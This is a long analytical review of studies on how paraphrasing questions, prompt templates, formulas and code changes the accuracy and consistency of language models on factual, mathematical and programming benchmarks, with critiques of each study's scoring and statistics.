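Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer to any wording as evidence that the model has the knowledge but can't always retrieve it. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely, because even a question about a capital city has thousands of possible answers. This gives the models too much credit, because a model that has narrowed the answer to three cities has a one in three chance of guessing correctly, and nine wordings give it several guesses. Some TruthfulQA questions also have only a few plausible answers.

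They tested a way to use this supposed knowledge. The model first wrote several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question, then gave one answer with all of them in view. The share of correct answers rose for six of seven models, including GPT-4.1 (from 39.4% to 41.8%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (from 9.2% to 12.3%), but fell for GPT-4o (from 20.9% to 18.4%).

For some models, the gain came with many more wrong answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%, while GPT-4.1's rose slightly, from 44% to 45%. The method seems to have made several models guess more often, which makes it a poor choice wherever a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

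### Did the paraphrases keep the meaning?

Five annotators judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs had exactly the same meaning. Their judgments matched the automatic checks for 92.4% of pairs on GSM8K, 94.6% on MATH-500, 96.9% on SimpleQA and 98.0% on TruthfulQA.

These rates are high for single pairs, but each question has several paraphrases. If 7.6% of GSM8K paraphrases change the meaning, and the errors are spread at random, the share of questions with at least one faulty paraphrase is

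1 − 0.924^8.4 ≈ 49%

The share would be lower than 49% if the errors were concentrated in a few awkward questions, and not every faulty paraphrase changes the answer. But 49% is well above the share of GSM8K questions on which GPT-4.1 had conflicting labels, so faulty paraphrases could in principle account for all of those conflicts.

On GSM8K, average accuracy fell for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. For GPT-4.1 it fell by 4.3 points, but accuracy based on the most common result across paraphrases fell by only 0.4. A few faulty paraphrases scattered across many questions would produce this pattern, because they would lower the average without changing the most common result. Paraphrases that are sound but hard to follow would do the same.

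Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that a second judge model also accepted. Agreement with the annotators rose to about 97.7%. By the same calculation, at most about 16% of questions would then have a faulty paraphrase. The researchers say their conclusions did not change, which is clearly true for weaker models. With GPT-5 as the second judge, Llama 3 8B's mismatch rate fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. But GPT-4.1's fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. Excluding the doubtful paraphrases removed between a third and a half of these two models' apparent inconsistency.

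Some of the remaining mismatches may be ordinary variation between runs, since the study did not measure how often a model gave different answers to the same wording. Such variation could come from the hardware, as the study ran the OpenAI models on the company's servers and the open models on several types of GPU. The lack of a baseline matters most for a mismatch rate as low as 3% on word problems, whose answers include several steps of working.

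All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages do not describe current models. The trends with size and thinking suggest that newer models will be more consistent on mathematics. The SimpleQA results give less reason to expect the same improvement on obscure facts.

### The case that scoring creates the problem

Early work on prompt wording found much larger effects. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts that contained worked examples. The accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 points between formats. That model is now mainly of historical interest, but the result helped establish the view that language models are fragile.

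Hua and colleagues argue that much of this apparent fragility comes from the scoring. They find it implausible that models trained on instructions in many formats should fail because an option is labelled "(1)" instead of "A:". They think a new instruction often changes how a model expresses its answer but not the answer itself. A scoring program that looks for particular words then marks a correct reply as wrong, and scoring by option probabilities doesn't use the reply at all.

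They also checked whether different instructions ranked the models in the same order. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the same school science questions, the average rank correlation between instructions was 0.30 when the probability method scored the answers and 0.92 when the judge model did (1 means identical rankings). Replacing the judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4o-mini made little difference.

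Competition mathematics served as a control because the conventional scoring program could recognise that two differently written formulas were equal. The rank correlation was 0.96 whether the program or the judge scored the answers, so the supposed sensitivity to wording was largely absent when the scoring rules were good enough.

This argument weakens some of the evidence from larger studies. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on about 265,000 paraphrases of multiple-choice questions. Scores fell significantly, although the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. The study took the most probable next token as the model's answer, which is close to the method that Hua and colleagues criticise. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66% on ARC-Challenge in the original wording, compared with 83% in the tests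 by Hua and colleagues, who used a judge. The two groups used different prompts and selections of questions, so scoring may not explain the whole gap. Still, some of the drop in scores under rewording could come from correct answers that the scoring missed.

The objection has less force against the Maryland study, which used judge models for factual answers and compared mathematical answers by value. Its results are also closer to those of Hua and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both groups tested GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA. In the Maryland study, the model was right on every wording or on none for 86% of questions. In the human grading by Hua and colleagues, the verdict was the same under every instruction for 88% of 50 questions. On competition mathematics, however, the figures for this model were 88% and 68% respectively.

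The comparison is rough because Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions around each question, not the question itself. Even so, scoring errors can explain many of the large changes in average scores, but not the changes that remain when people read and judge the answers.

### When the answer survives and the format doesn't

A lenient judge can also accept a correct answer in the wrong format, which may be useless if software has to read the reply. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, describe models that "break character" when an input is paraphrased. Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured the effect of rewording on one strict format.

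Eight open models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had to sort 4,000 short news texts into four categories. Each reply had to be in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, and include the category, a short excerpt from the text and a list of three phrases that supported the choice. Each model ran four versions of the instructions three times each, at a low temperature of 0.2.

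The table shows the percentage of replies from which a program could extract valid JSON.

| Model | Base instructions | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6 | 31.2 | 97.9 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 96.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.1 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.8 |

With each rewording, Qwen2.5 chose the same category as under the base instructions for 94% to 95% of the news texts. Random variation can't explain the format failures, because when Maiti and Chowdhury repeated the base instructions, Qwen2.5 gave extractable JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of the texts.

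However, the four versions were not quite equivalent. The base instructions and the second rewording specify that the three phrases must form a "list". The first and third rewordings omit this word, and Qwen2.5 failed on only those two. In the example Maiti and Chowdhury print, the model chose the right category but wrote the phrases without the square brackets that make a list in JSON. It may have failed because these rewordings didn't specify a list.

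This can't explain Llama 3's results, because the model failed on the second rewording, which does ask for a list, and did well on the third, which doesn't. Mistral was steady throughout. It is fair to conclude that rewording can break a format without changing the underlying answer, at least in small models. It is less certain how many of the failures come from wording alone, because only about half of Qwen2.5's replies met every requirement even under the base instructions, since many constraints concerned matters such as the length of the excerpt.

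### Familiar wording as a cause

One possible cause is that models handle common phrasing better because it appeared more often in their training data. *Adam's Law* (2026) proposes as a general rule that, of two prompts with the same meaning, the one with more frequent sentences should work better. Companies rarely publish their training data, so the paper estimates frequency from online text and refines the estimate with text that the models generate when asked to complete stories.

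Even if models did better on questions with common wording, that would not show that frequency is the cause. Common sentences also tend to use simpler words and grammar, which could make a question easier to process even if the model had seen neither version. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know what was in the training data, or train models on text after deliberately varying how often chosen phrases appear in it.

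*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) compared original and paraphrased prompts in a narrower test, by their similarity to the closest training example. Prompts near a training example sometimes had higher accuracy. But most of the paraphrases that scored above 0.8 were no closer to the training data than the originals, and there was no evidence that closeness made them better. This counts against the idea that a good paraphrase works by matching a particular remembered example. Common phrasing could still have a broader advantage, because a sentence can be ordinary English without closely resembling any single training example.

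In that work, always choosing the best paraphrase would have raised Llama 3 8B's performance by 21.1%, enough to overtake the 70-billion-parameter version. This is an upper limit, because users normally can't identify the best wording without a way to score the answers.

Models have probably seen the original wording of popular test questions during training, so they should do better on it than on new paraphrases. The Maryland results only partly fit this explanation. All 13 models did better on the original wording of GSM8K, although faulty paraphrases could have had the same effect. On TruthfulQA, rewording raised average accuracy for five of the 13, and GPT-4.1's losses and gains on SimpleQA were almost equal. Faghih and colleagues conclude that memorised test questions can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that different wordings trigger different internal computations and so retrieve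 different associations, but they did not test this by looking inside the models.

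## The same programming task in other words

Algebra can prove that two versions of a formula are equivalent, whereas two descriptions of a programming task may seem to mean the same thing without anyone being able to prove it. In *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Sarker, Downing and colleagues (2026) rewrote the formulas in programming requests and left the rest of the text alone. One request asks for a C program that takes a number b and returns every b-digit number x that is the b-th power of a natural number a. For b = 2, the answers are 16, 25, 36, 49, 64 and 81. The original request states the condition as x = aᵇ, and a rewritten one uses x + b = aᵇ + b.

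For the first version, GPT-4o wrote a program that sets x to aᵇ. For the second, it wrote one that sets x to aᵇ + b, which gives 18 instead of 16. The model kept the b on the right-hand side of the equation but left out the one on the left.

### Rewriting a formula step by step

Let P(T, F) be a request with text T and formula F, and let G be the model that turns it into a program. Sarker and colleagues call G syntactically robust if

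G(P(T, F₁)) ≡ G(P(T, F₂)) whenever F₁ ≡ F₂

where ≡ means that two formulas or two programs are equivalent. But a model that answered every request with a program that prints 0 would meet this definition. The researchers therefore wrote a correct reference program for each task. A model's score is the share of rewritten formulas for which its program matches the reference. This makes the score a measure of correctness more than of consistency, since a model that writes the same wrong program for every version of a formula gets zero.

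Each rewriting step makes one small change, such as adding a term to both sides, multiplying both sides by a number or renaming a variable. A version's distance from the original is the number of steps between them. The researchers made up to 20 versions of each formula at every distance from one to five, which gave about 4,000 rewritten requests for 52 tasks. They ran each request five times and compared the programs with the reference on 100 random inputs. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs would pass this test 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), although a manual check of 100 programs found no incorrect program that had passed.

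The main comparison used 33 of the tasks and four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Meta's older CodeLlama. Every model's score fell as the distance grew. GPT-4o averaged 83.9% over all distances, and 87.4% when told to reason step by step.

Models scored lower, and rewriting the task hurt them more, when they had to derive a new formula instead of copying the given one. For example, two requests give the formula 9.8ab/d² for the force between two bodies. The first asks for a program that prints the force, so the model can copy the formula into the code. The second asks for the work needed to move one body from distance c to distance e, so the model has to integrate the formula and get 9.8ab(1/c − 1/e). Models averaged 83.8% on tasks of the first type and 42.9% on the second, and rewriting lowered these scores by about 8% and 30% respectively. Rewriting has less effect when the model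 can copy the formula because extra terms cancel when the program runs. If the formula ends in "+ 7 − 7", a program that includes both terms still prints the right force.

Some programs counted as failures for reasons other than misreading the formula. Llama 3.1 70B wrote about 150 programs that ignored the user's input, and CodeLlama wrote about 600. Both models also sometimes used C++ or Python when the request specified C.

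The proof of equivalence also has limits. One rule divides both sides of an equation by a number, which is harmless in algebra, but in C, dividing one whole number by another discards the remainder, so 8 / 7 and 13 / 7 both give 1. A program that copied such an equation literally could treat 8 and 13 as equal.

### Simplifying the formula first

The proposed remedy is to have an ordinary program simplify the formula before passing it to the model. The program moves everything to one side of the equation, then cancels redundant terms until no simplification rule applies. It turns x + b = aᵇ + b into x + b − aᵇ − b = 0, then into x − aᵇ = 0. This raised the average score on rewritten formulas from 54.1% to 74.4%. If two versions simplify to exactly the same formula, the requests become identical, and the answers can differ only as they would between repeated runs of the same request.

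The test favoured this remedy because many of the simplification rules undo the rewriting rules used in the experiment. The remedy can only help with rewritings that someone has already written a rule for.

Rewriting a task may also matter less for newer models. Sarker and colleagues measured which types of rewriting lowered GPT-3.5's score the most, then used only the most harmful half. On tasks that required mathematical reasoning, GPT-3.5 averaged 14.6% with these types and 36.1% with random rewriting. Five steps of rewriting with the same types lowered the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini by only 1.95%. Models that work through the algebra before writing code may largely avoid the problem, but the study tested only one such model.

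### Typos, synonyms and paraphrases

Most requests contain no formula, so researchers have to change the words. Much of this work started from *ReCode* (2022), which applied more than 30 kinds of change to the problems in HumanEval and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) changed increasing portions of a request and measured how much the resulting code differed from the original code. One method replaced characters with those on neighbouring keys, another replaced words with synonyms from a dictionary database, and a third used a Gemini model to write paraphrases. The researchers sent each request five times at temperature 0 to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

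They compared programs using TSED, a measure based on how many edits it takes to turn one program's syntax tree into the other's. A syntax tree shows how a program's parts fit inside one another. A loop, for example, is a branch that contains the statements it repeats. TSED is 1 for identical trees and 0 for completely different ones.

Typos had the largest effect. Similarity to the original code fell to about 0.3 when 60% of the characters were wrong, though few people could read a request with that many errors. With synonyms, similarity dropped sharply as the share of replaced words rose to 10%, then declined gradually. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ended just below 0.5, while Gemini stayed above 0.6. Paraphrases showed a similar pattern.

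Unlike many rewording experiments, this one has a baseline for repeated runs. GPT-4o mini and Gemini had a similarity of about 0.9 between runs of an unchanged request, and the other two models were less stable. The baseline also depended on the task, and was only 0.7 for 22 open-ended tasks that the researchers wrote, including games and simulations. Changing 10% of the request lowered similarity on these tasks to below 0.5. If the baseline were assumed to be 1, the effect of rewording would appear more than twice as large as it was.

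The models' code was most stable for programming puzzles that had long been on LeetCode, and somewhat less stable for 20 puzzles published in March 2025. Paleyes and colleagues think the models had seen the old puzzles in training and could recognise them even in a garbled request. A model that looks consistent on a well-known test can therefore be much less consistent on a user's own task.

### Programs that look different and programs that act differently

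Like text similarity, syntax-tree similarity is a poor guide to how programs behave. Paleyes and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that differences in structure still matter to people who review and maintain the code. However, the measure overstates how inconsistent the programs are in what they do for users.

A test suite understates inconsistency because it can miss the inputs on which two programs differ. It also gives the same result for two programs that fail in different ways. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes such a pair. The task is to order jobs, given when each becomes available and how long it takes, with the shortest waiting job going first. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model from Alibaba, received the task description once as written and once with irregular capital letters.

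The first program sorts all the jobs by length and ignores when they become available. The second keeps track of time but never removes a finished job from its list, so as printed in the paper it would run forever. Both would fail a test suite, so the pass/fail result would not change, but running them side by side would show that they behave differently. One pair isn't enough to tell whether the capital letters or variation between repeated runs caused the difference.

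The most direct way to measure consistency is therefore to run both programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs, which requires no reference program.

### How many words does it take?

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, use this kind of comparison to search for the smallest change in wording that changes a program's behaviour. They start with a description, such as "Write a Java program to replace a specified character with another character", and create new versions by replacing one or more words with related ones. They sort these from most to least similar to the original, then have the model write a program for each in turn. The search stops at the first program that behaves differently from the original one. The description that produced it and the one just before it form what the researchers call a tipping point.

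They applied the method to 900 Java tasks and four models that are now very old: Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 13B and Falcon 7B. On average, behaviour changed after two or three words were replaced with their second or third closest alternative. Smaller changes were enough for tasks whose reference solutions had more branches and loops.

Many of the altered descriptions change the original meaning. The method takes replacement words from GloVe, a model that places words close together if they appear in similar contexts. Such words are often not synonyms. For "character", the closest alternatives include "protagonist", and one altered description asks for a program "to replace a specified protagonist while another character". Paul and colleagues allow such errors on purpose because human users also choose wrong words. Their results are therefore about robustness more than consistency, since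 a description like that has no clear correct program.

The search also runs each description only once, so it can't separate the effect of wording from variation between runs of the same description. If two runs of the same description gave programs with different behaviour 7% of the time, the search would stop after about 14 attempts on average, even if wording had no effect. The actual searches took an average of 14 or 15 requests per task, so chance remains a possible explanation for the tipping points.

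### Accuracy, stability and rankings

The more problems a model solves, the more its score can fall, and the less it can rise, when the problems are reworded. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini reword the HumanEval problems in vaguer language without dropping any explicit requirement. One version kept the name of the function that the tested model had to write, and another changed it too, for example from "intersperse" to "place_between". The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved at the first attempt, for six of the ten models tested.

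| Model | Original | Reworded | Reworded and renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 96.3 | 90.9 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.4 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 65.9 | 54.9 | 54.3 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51.2 | 41.5 | 45.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 37.2 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

GPT-5-mini had the highest original score but lost 5.4 points from rewording alone, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lost only 1.3. Claude Sonnet 4 lost points only after the function name changed. The name may have indicated what the program should do, or helped the model recognise a problem from its training data. One problem is worth 0.6 points, so the smallest differences in the table mean little.

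Pan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation*, wrote 100 versions of the prompt template for each of eight coding tasks and tested them on ten open models. They found no clear correlation between a model's capability and its sensitivity to the template. *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* likewise describes accuracy and stability as decoupled. Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4o with rewritten formulas, but Liu and colleagues tested six models on two sets of coding problems and found that its benefit depended on the model, the task and the prompt.

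Pan and colleagues also found that the choice of template can change how models rank, especially models from the same family. The best templates for one model were often not the best for another, so no single template is fair to all models. A developer choosing between two closely matched models should therefore compare them with several templates.

Across 100 templates, CodeLlama-7B's scores on a task about predicting what code does ranged from 5.4% below the original to 11% above it. This range can exaggerate the size of the effect because it compares the worst and best templates. If the scores follow a bell curve, the range covers about five standard deviations, so one standard deviation is a little over 3%. Some of the variation may also come from scoring, because the templates changed the tags that mark the answer.

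### Requests with several right programs

A vague request can have several correct readings, so two different programs may both be right. A change in behaviour then need not count against the model, unlike in the cases so far. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) tests deliberately flawed descriptions. GPT-4 rewrote the problems in HumanEval and MBPP to be incomplete (omitting a requirement), ambiguous (having more than one interpretation) or contradictory (making conflicting demands). Five researchers reviewed the results and corrected those that seemed unnatural or lacked the intended flaw.

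The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt.

| Description | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8 | 86.0 |
| Incomplete | 45.1 | 61.1 |
| Ambiguous | 34.8 | 56.1 |
| Contradictory | 6.7 | 8.5 |

These drops are far larger than those from rewording, but the study still used the original tests. A program could follow a reasonable reading of the new description and fail because the tests are based on a different one. When a description contradicts itself, no program can meet every requirement, so we can learn little about the model from a low score.

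One MBPP problem asks for the volume of a triangular prism. When the description left out "triangular", a model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input. Multiplying the base area by the length correctly gives the volume of any prism, although Larbi and colleagues call the function useless. Another version described "a three-sided form stretched across a distance", and the model returned only the area of the triangle. This answer is harder to defend, because the stretching matters on any reading of the description.

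A fair test therefore has to look at the inputs on which two programs disagree. At least one program is wrong if the request specifies the correct output for such an input, but both may be right if it doesn't. For example, in the instructions that Larbi and colleagues gave to GPT-4, "returns a new list sorted in ascending order" specifies the output, while "returns a sorted version" leaves the order open. For the list [2, 1, 3], both [1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 1] satisfy the second request, but [1, 2] satisfies neither request.

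Ambiguity can also make rewording look more harmful than it is. Suppose a request has two readings, and the model follows the first in 70% of runs. A paraphrase that makes the second reading slightly more natural could change the behaviour of many programs without making any of them wrong. Running the original wording several times would help detect this, because both behaviours would already appear. The low baseline similarity of the open-ended tasks in *Code Roulette* may partly reflect the fact that they can be read in more than one way.

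When a description can be read in ways that lead to different programs, a model should often ask the user which one they meant. The models in this study seldom recognised that a description was unclear. Larbi and colleagues gave them 600 descriptions, half clear and half unclear, and asked them to tell which were which. The best score was 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Newer models may do better. Users can't rely on disagreement between programs to reveal every ambiguity, because a model may choose the same wrong reading each time.

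### When a vaguer request does better

When Akli and colleagues removed one requirement from each description, the share of problems the ten models solved fell by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval but only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. Part of this difference arises because some weaker models solved under 10% of the competition problems to begin with, so their scores couldn't fall much. But Claude Sonnet 4, which solved about half of the competition problems, also lost only 1.5 points on them, compared with 9.7 on HumanEval.

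Akli and colleagues attribute this to repetition. A HumanEval description is usually a short comment of about 230 characters, while a competition problem also gives the input format, input limits and worked examples. If one part is missing, the others may still show what the program has to do. Many of the deleted lines were also limits on input size, which affect how fast a program must be but not the correct output for any valid input.

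The average change was again small, but many individual results flipped. When Akli and colleagues made the competition problems vaguer, an average of 41 problems per model went from fail to pass and 43 from pass to fail. On HumanEval, an average of 8 went from fail to pass and 20 from pass to fail.

In one of the competition problems, the task is to find the shortest route that visits every city in a network of roads without loops. The traveller must take every road twice, except those on the longest path between two cities, which can be left until last and need no return trip. The answer is therefore twice the total length of the roads minus the length of that path. In the example, the total is 9 and the longest path is 7, so the answer is 11. A model subtracted the longest single road, which is 4, and got 14. After the researchers deleted the line saying road lengths could be as high as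 a billion, the model subtracted the longest path and passed.

The researchers think the line, together with a warning about very large numbers, led the model to a familiar but wrong method. They propose similar causes for other improvements, such as variable names that lead a model to reproduce a memorised solution. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers based them on reading pairs of prompts and programs after the fact. Any change to a prompt, even a meaningless one, can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Such changes would fix about as many programs as they break, as happened on LiveCodeBench.

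Akli and colleagues argue that the effect is systematic because 69 of the 1,055 competition problems went from failed to solved for at least two models when the wording was vaguer. But chance alone would produce nearly 60 such problems if each model's improvements were spread randomly. For deleted requirements, chance would produce about 31, and the actual count was 27. Chance would produce even more overlap if very easy and very hard problems rarely change outcome.

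Vaguer wording fixed 15 problems for three or more models, compared with about six expected if the fixes were spread across problems at random, so a few descriptions may contain misleading details. Researchers could run both versions of those 15 problems many times to see whether the improvement recurs, and restore the deleted words one at a time to find which ones caused the failures.

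## The same program written another way: the MuCoCo tests

Chua, Lwin and Soremekun (2026) tested seven models with MuCoCo, a tool that rewrites the code in a task instead of its description. It rewrites programs from existing test sets without changing what they do, then checks whether a model's answers change. The answers changed in 21,924 of 147,935 tests, or 14.82%.

### How a test works

MuCoCo takes a task from a public test set and checks that the official solution passes the task's test suite. It gives the task to the model and stores the answer. It then chooses one of 11 transformations and checks that the program allows it, since a program without a "for" loop can't have one replaced. After rewriting the program, it runs the test suite again to confirm that the behaviour hasn't changed. Finally, it gives the new version to the model and compares the two answers.

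The second run of the test suite helps detect rewrites that change what the program does. Swapping the two sides of an addition is harmless for numbers, but Python also uses "+" to join pieces of text, and "ab" + "c" is not the same as "c" + "ab". The second run reveals such a mistake only if it makes one of the tests fail.

| Group | Transformation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Random renaming | `text` becomes `TYesQRBm` |
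| Lexical | Sequential renaming | `text` becomes `var1` |
| Lexical | Other quotation marks | `'.'` becomes `"."` |
| Syntactic | "For" loop to "while" loop | The program advances its own counter |
| Syntactic | "For" loop to "enumerate" | The loop also numbers the items |
| Logical | De Morgan's law | `a and b` becomes `not (not a or not b)` |
| Logical | Negated truth values | `True` becomes `not False` |
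| Logical | Swapped order | `start + 1` becomes `1 + start` |
| Logical | Unfolded constants (three versions) | `3` becomes `1 + 2` or `3 * 1` |

The tests included four kinds of task. In multiple-choice questions, the model picks the missing part of a program from four options. In output prediction, it gets a program and an input and works out the result. In input prediction, it says whether a given input would produce a given output. In code generation, it writes a program from a description and a header that names the function and its inputs. The header contains almost no code to rewrite, so MuCoCo made only lexical changes to the code generation tasks.

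### Right, wrong and differently wrong

MuCoCo sorts inconsistencies into three types. In a correctness-based inconsistency, or flip, one answer is right and the other is wrong. In an incorrectness-based inconsistency, both answers are wrong in different ways, for example because two programs fail different tests. In an invalidity-based inconsistency, only one of the answers is unusable, such as a program that won't run. Flips made up 55.1% of the inconsistencies, pairs of different wrong answers 44.5% and invalid answers 0.4%, so counting only flips would have missed almost half of them.

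The paper's main example is a short function from CruxEval, a set of 800 tasks about predicting what programs do. The table shows the function's first three lines before and after random renaming.

| Original | Renamed |
|---|---|
| `def f(text, n):` | `def dOdtZZSuisMB(TYesQRBm, mXDbZtJMZFV):` |
| `if n < 0 or len(text) <= n:` | `if mXDbZtJMZFV < 0 or len(TYesQRBm) <= mXDbZtJMZFV:` |
| `return text` | `return TYesQRBm` |

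The correct output is 'br', and the models gave it for the original version. For the renamed version, the printed results show five models answering ['bR'], a list containing the text with a capital R. The accompanying discussion names only four of them, GPT-4o, Qwen, DeepSeek and Codestral.

If the condition in the second line is false, the function copies the first n characters of the text and compares the copy with those same characters. It never finds a difference, so it returns an empty text. The function can therefore return only the whole text or nothing, and the input must have been 'br'. No step adds a capital letter or makes a list, yet models from several companies made the same two mistakes. Chua and colleagues don't print the input, so readers can't rule out a fault in the test, such as a different input in the renamed version.

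In another example, which is easier to interpret, a one-line function returns True if a text is not a decimal number. Two models changed their answer from True to False when the function's name changed from "f" to "generic_function1" and its input's name changed from "text" to "var1".

### Tasks, transformations and the direction of change

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Inconsistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
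| Code generation | 57.66 | 27.15 |
| Multiple choice | 64.04 | 22.35 |
| Output prediction | 62.82 | 18.99 |
| Input prediction | 78.97 | 6.65 |

Chua and colleagues attribute the low rate for input prediction to easy problems, but the question format also matters. The model can only answer True or False, so two wrong answers can't differ. For the tasks taken from HumanEval, the right answer is always True, so a model that answered True every time would be both correct and perfectly consistent.

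Lexical changes had the highest overall rate of inconsistency (16.28%), followed by logical changes (13.91%) and syntactic ones (11.59%). The researchers take this as a sign that models depend on meaningful names. But only the lexical group includes code generation, the task with the highest rate. Without code generation, the lexical rate would be about 13%, slightly below the logical rate. On multiple-choice questions, logical changes led to inconsistency in 38.5% of tests and lexical changes in 10%.

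Judging by the numbers of wrong and invalid answers, the models' average accuracy hardly changed, from about 70% on the original versions to 69% on the rewritten ones. By the same estimate, about 7,100 answers went from right to wrong and 5,000 from wrong to right. The paper attributes most of the inconsistency to the rewritten programs, but about 40% of these changes were improvements.

In a smaller experiment, applying two transformations at once raised the inconsistency rate from 19.36% to 25.17%. Another experiment used three open models and discarded answers that the model gave a low probability. Raising the minimum probability from 50% to 99% lowered inconsistency from 8.03% to 1.89% but left more questions unanswered.

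### Is GPT-5 more consistent, or just right more often?

GPT-5 was inconsistent in 2.92% of its tests, compared with 18.15% for GPT-4o and 21.22% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 was also right much more often, and two right answers always count as consistent. It was 95.84% accurate on both versions, so at most 8.32% of its pairs could contain a wrong answer, even if it never got both versions of the same task wrong. Its inconsistency rate therefore could not have reached GPT-4o's.

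One way to allow for this is to calculate how often a model would flip if its two answers were independent. If it answers each version correctly with probability p, it gets the first right and the second wrong with probability p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so the model would flip on 2p(1 − p) of pairs.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Inconsistency (%) | 2p(1 − p) (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
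| GPT-5 | 95.84 | 2.92 | 8.0 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 71.86 | 12.73 | 40.4 | 0.31 |
| Codestral | 69.14 | 14.51 | 42.7 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 66.99 | 18.15 | 44.2 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.80 | 16.53 | 44.4 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.60 | 17.69 | 46.3 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.00 | 21.22 | 50.0 | 0.42 |

GPT-4o's inconsistency rate was 6.2 times GPT-5's, and a factor of about 5.5 would be expected from the difference in accuracy alone. GPT-5's higher accuracy therefore accounts for most of its lead in consistency. By the ratio in the last column, GPT-5 does no better than DeepSeek-V3.2 and slightly worse than the much smaller Qwen model.

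The ratio is only a rough guide because the formula counts only flips, while the measured rate also includes pairs of different wrong answers. The paper doesn't report the two separately for each model. GPT-5 was seldom wrong, so it probably had few pairs of different wrong answers, and counting only flips might make its ratio higher than GPT-4o's.

The formula also assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of solving each of two thirds of the tasks and a 10% chance of solving each of the rest. Its accuracy is 67%, for which the formula gives 44%. But if its two answers to each task are independent, it will flip on only 12% of pairs, because it gets most tasks either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The ratio is then 0.28, even though rewriting has no effect. So we can't tell from a ratio of 0.4 how much of the inconsistency came from the rewriting.

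Repeated runs of the original programs would help answer that question, but Chua and colleagues report none. They set the temperature to 0 for every model except GPT-5, which has no such setting. Short answers at temperature 0 seldom vary between runs, so the lack of repeated runs matters less for output prediction than for code generation. It also matters for GPT-5, since ordinary variation between runs could account for much of a rate as low as 2.92%.

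The seven models probably took about the same number of tests, because the average of their inconsistency rates is 14.82%, the same as the rate for all tests together. All seven also have results for code generation, where GPT-5's rate was 12.6% and GPT-4o's was 16.2%. The published totals imply that code generation made up about 12% of the tests. On the other tasks, the rates would then be about 1.6% for GPT-5 and 18.4% for GPT-4o.

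Nearly all of GPT-5's lead thus comes from answering questions about existing programs, not from writing new ones. The researchers attribute the lead to its ability to reason, which would help it follow a program step by step, although they had set its reasoning to the minimum. For a developer who wants a model to write code, the 12.6% is more relevant than the 2.92%.

### Turbulence and the claim to be first

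Chua and colleagues compare MuCoCo with Turbulence, a set of tests that varies the numbers or other details in a task. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson describe one of its 60 templates in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*. The model must write a function that adds up the even numbers between two positions in a list. One version may use positions 1 to 8, and another 100 to 200. The template also produces a matching test suite and reference solution for each version.

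Honarvar and colleagues call the versions of a template a neighbourhood and state that they are not equivalent. For example, a program that is correct for positions 1 to 8 is wrong for positions 100 to 200. Turbulence therefore tests robustness, not consistency as defined here. They argue that the versions should be about equally hard, so a model that solves most but not all of them has a gap in its ability to generalise. This argument is convincing when only the positions change, but less so when one detail determines whether the program must sort in ascending or descending order.

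They tested 22 models at two temperatures and collected 1.32 million responses. Every model solved only part of some neighbourhoods. Lowering the temperature to 0 made some models more reliable when they repeated the same task, but had little effect on overall accuracy.

Chua and colleagues applied MuCoCo's transformations to the Turbulence tasks and found inconsistency in 41.39% of tests, compared with 33.80% for Turbulence alone. They present this as a 22% improvement, but the rates for each task lead to a different conclusion.

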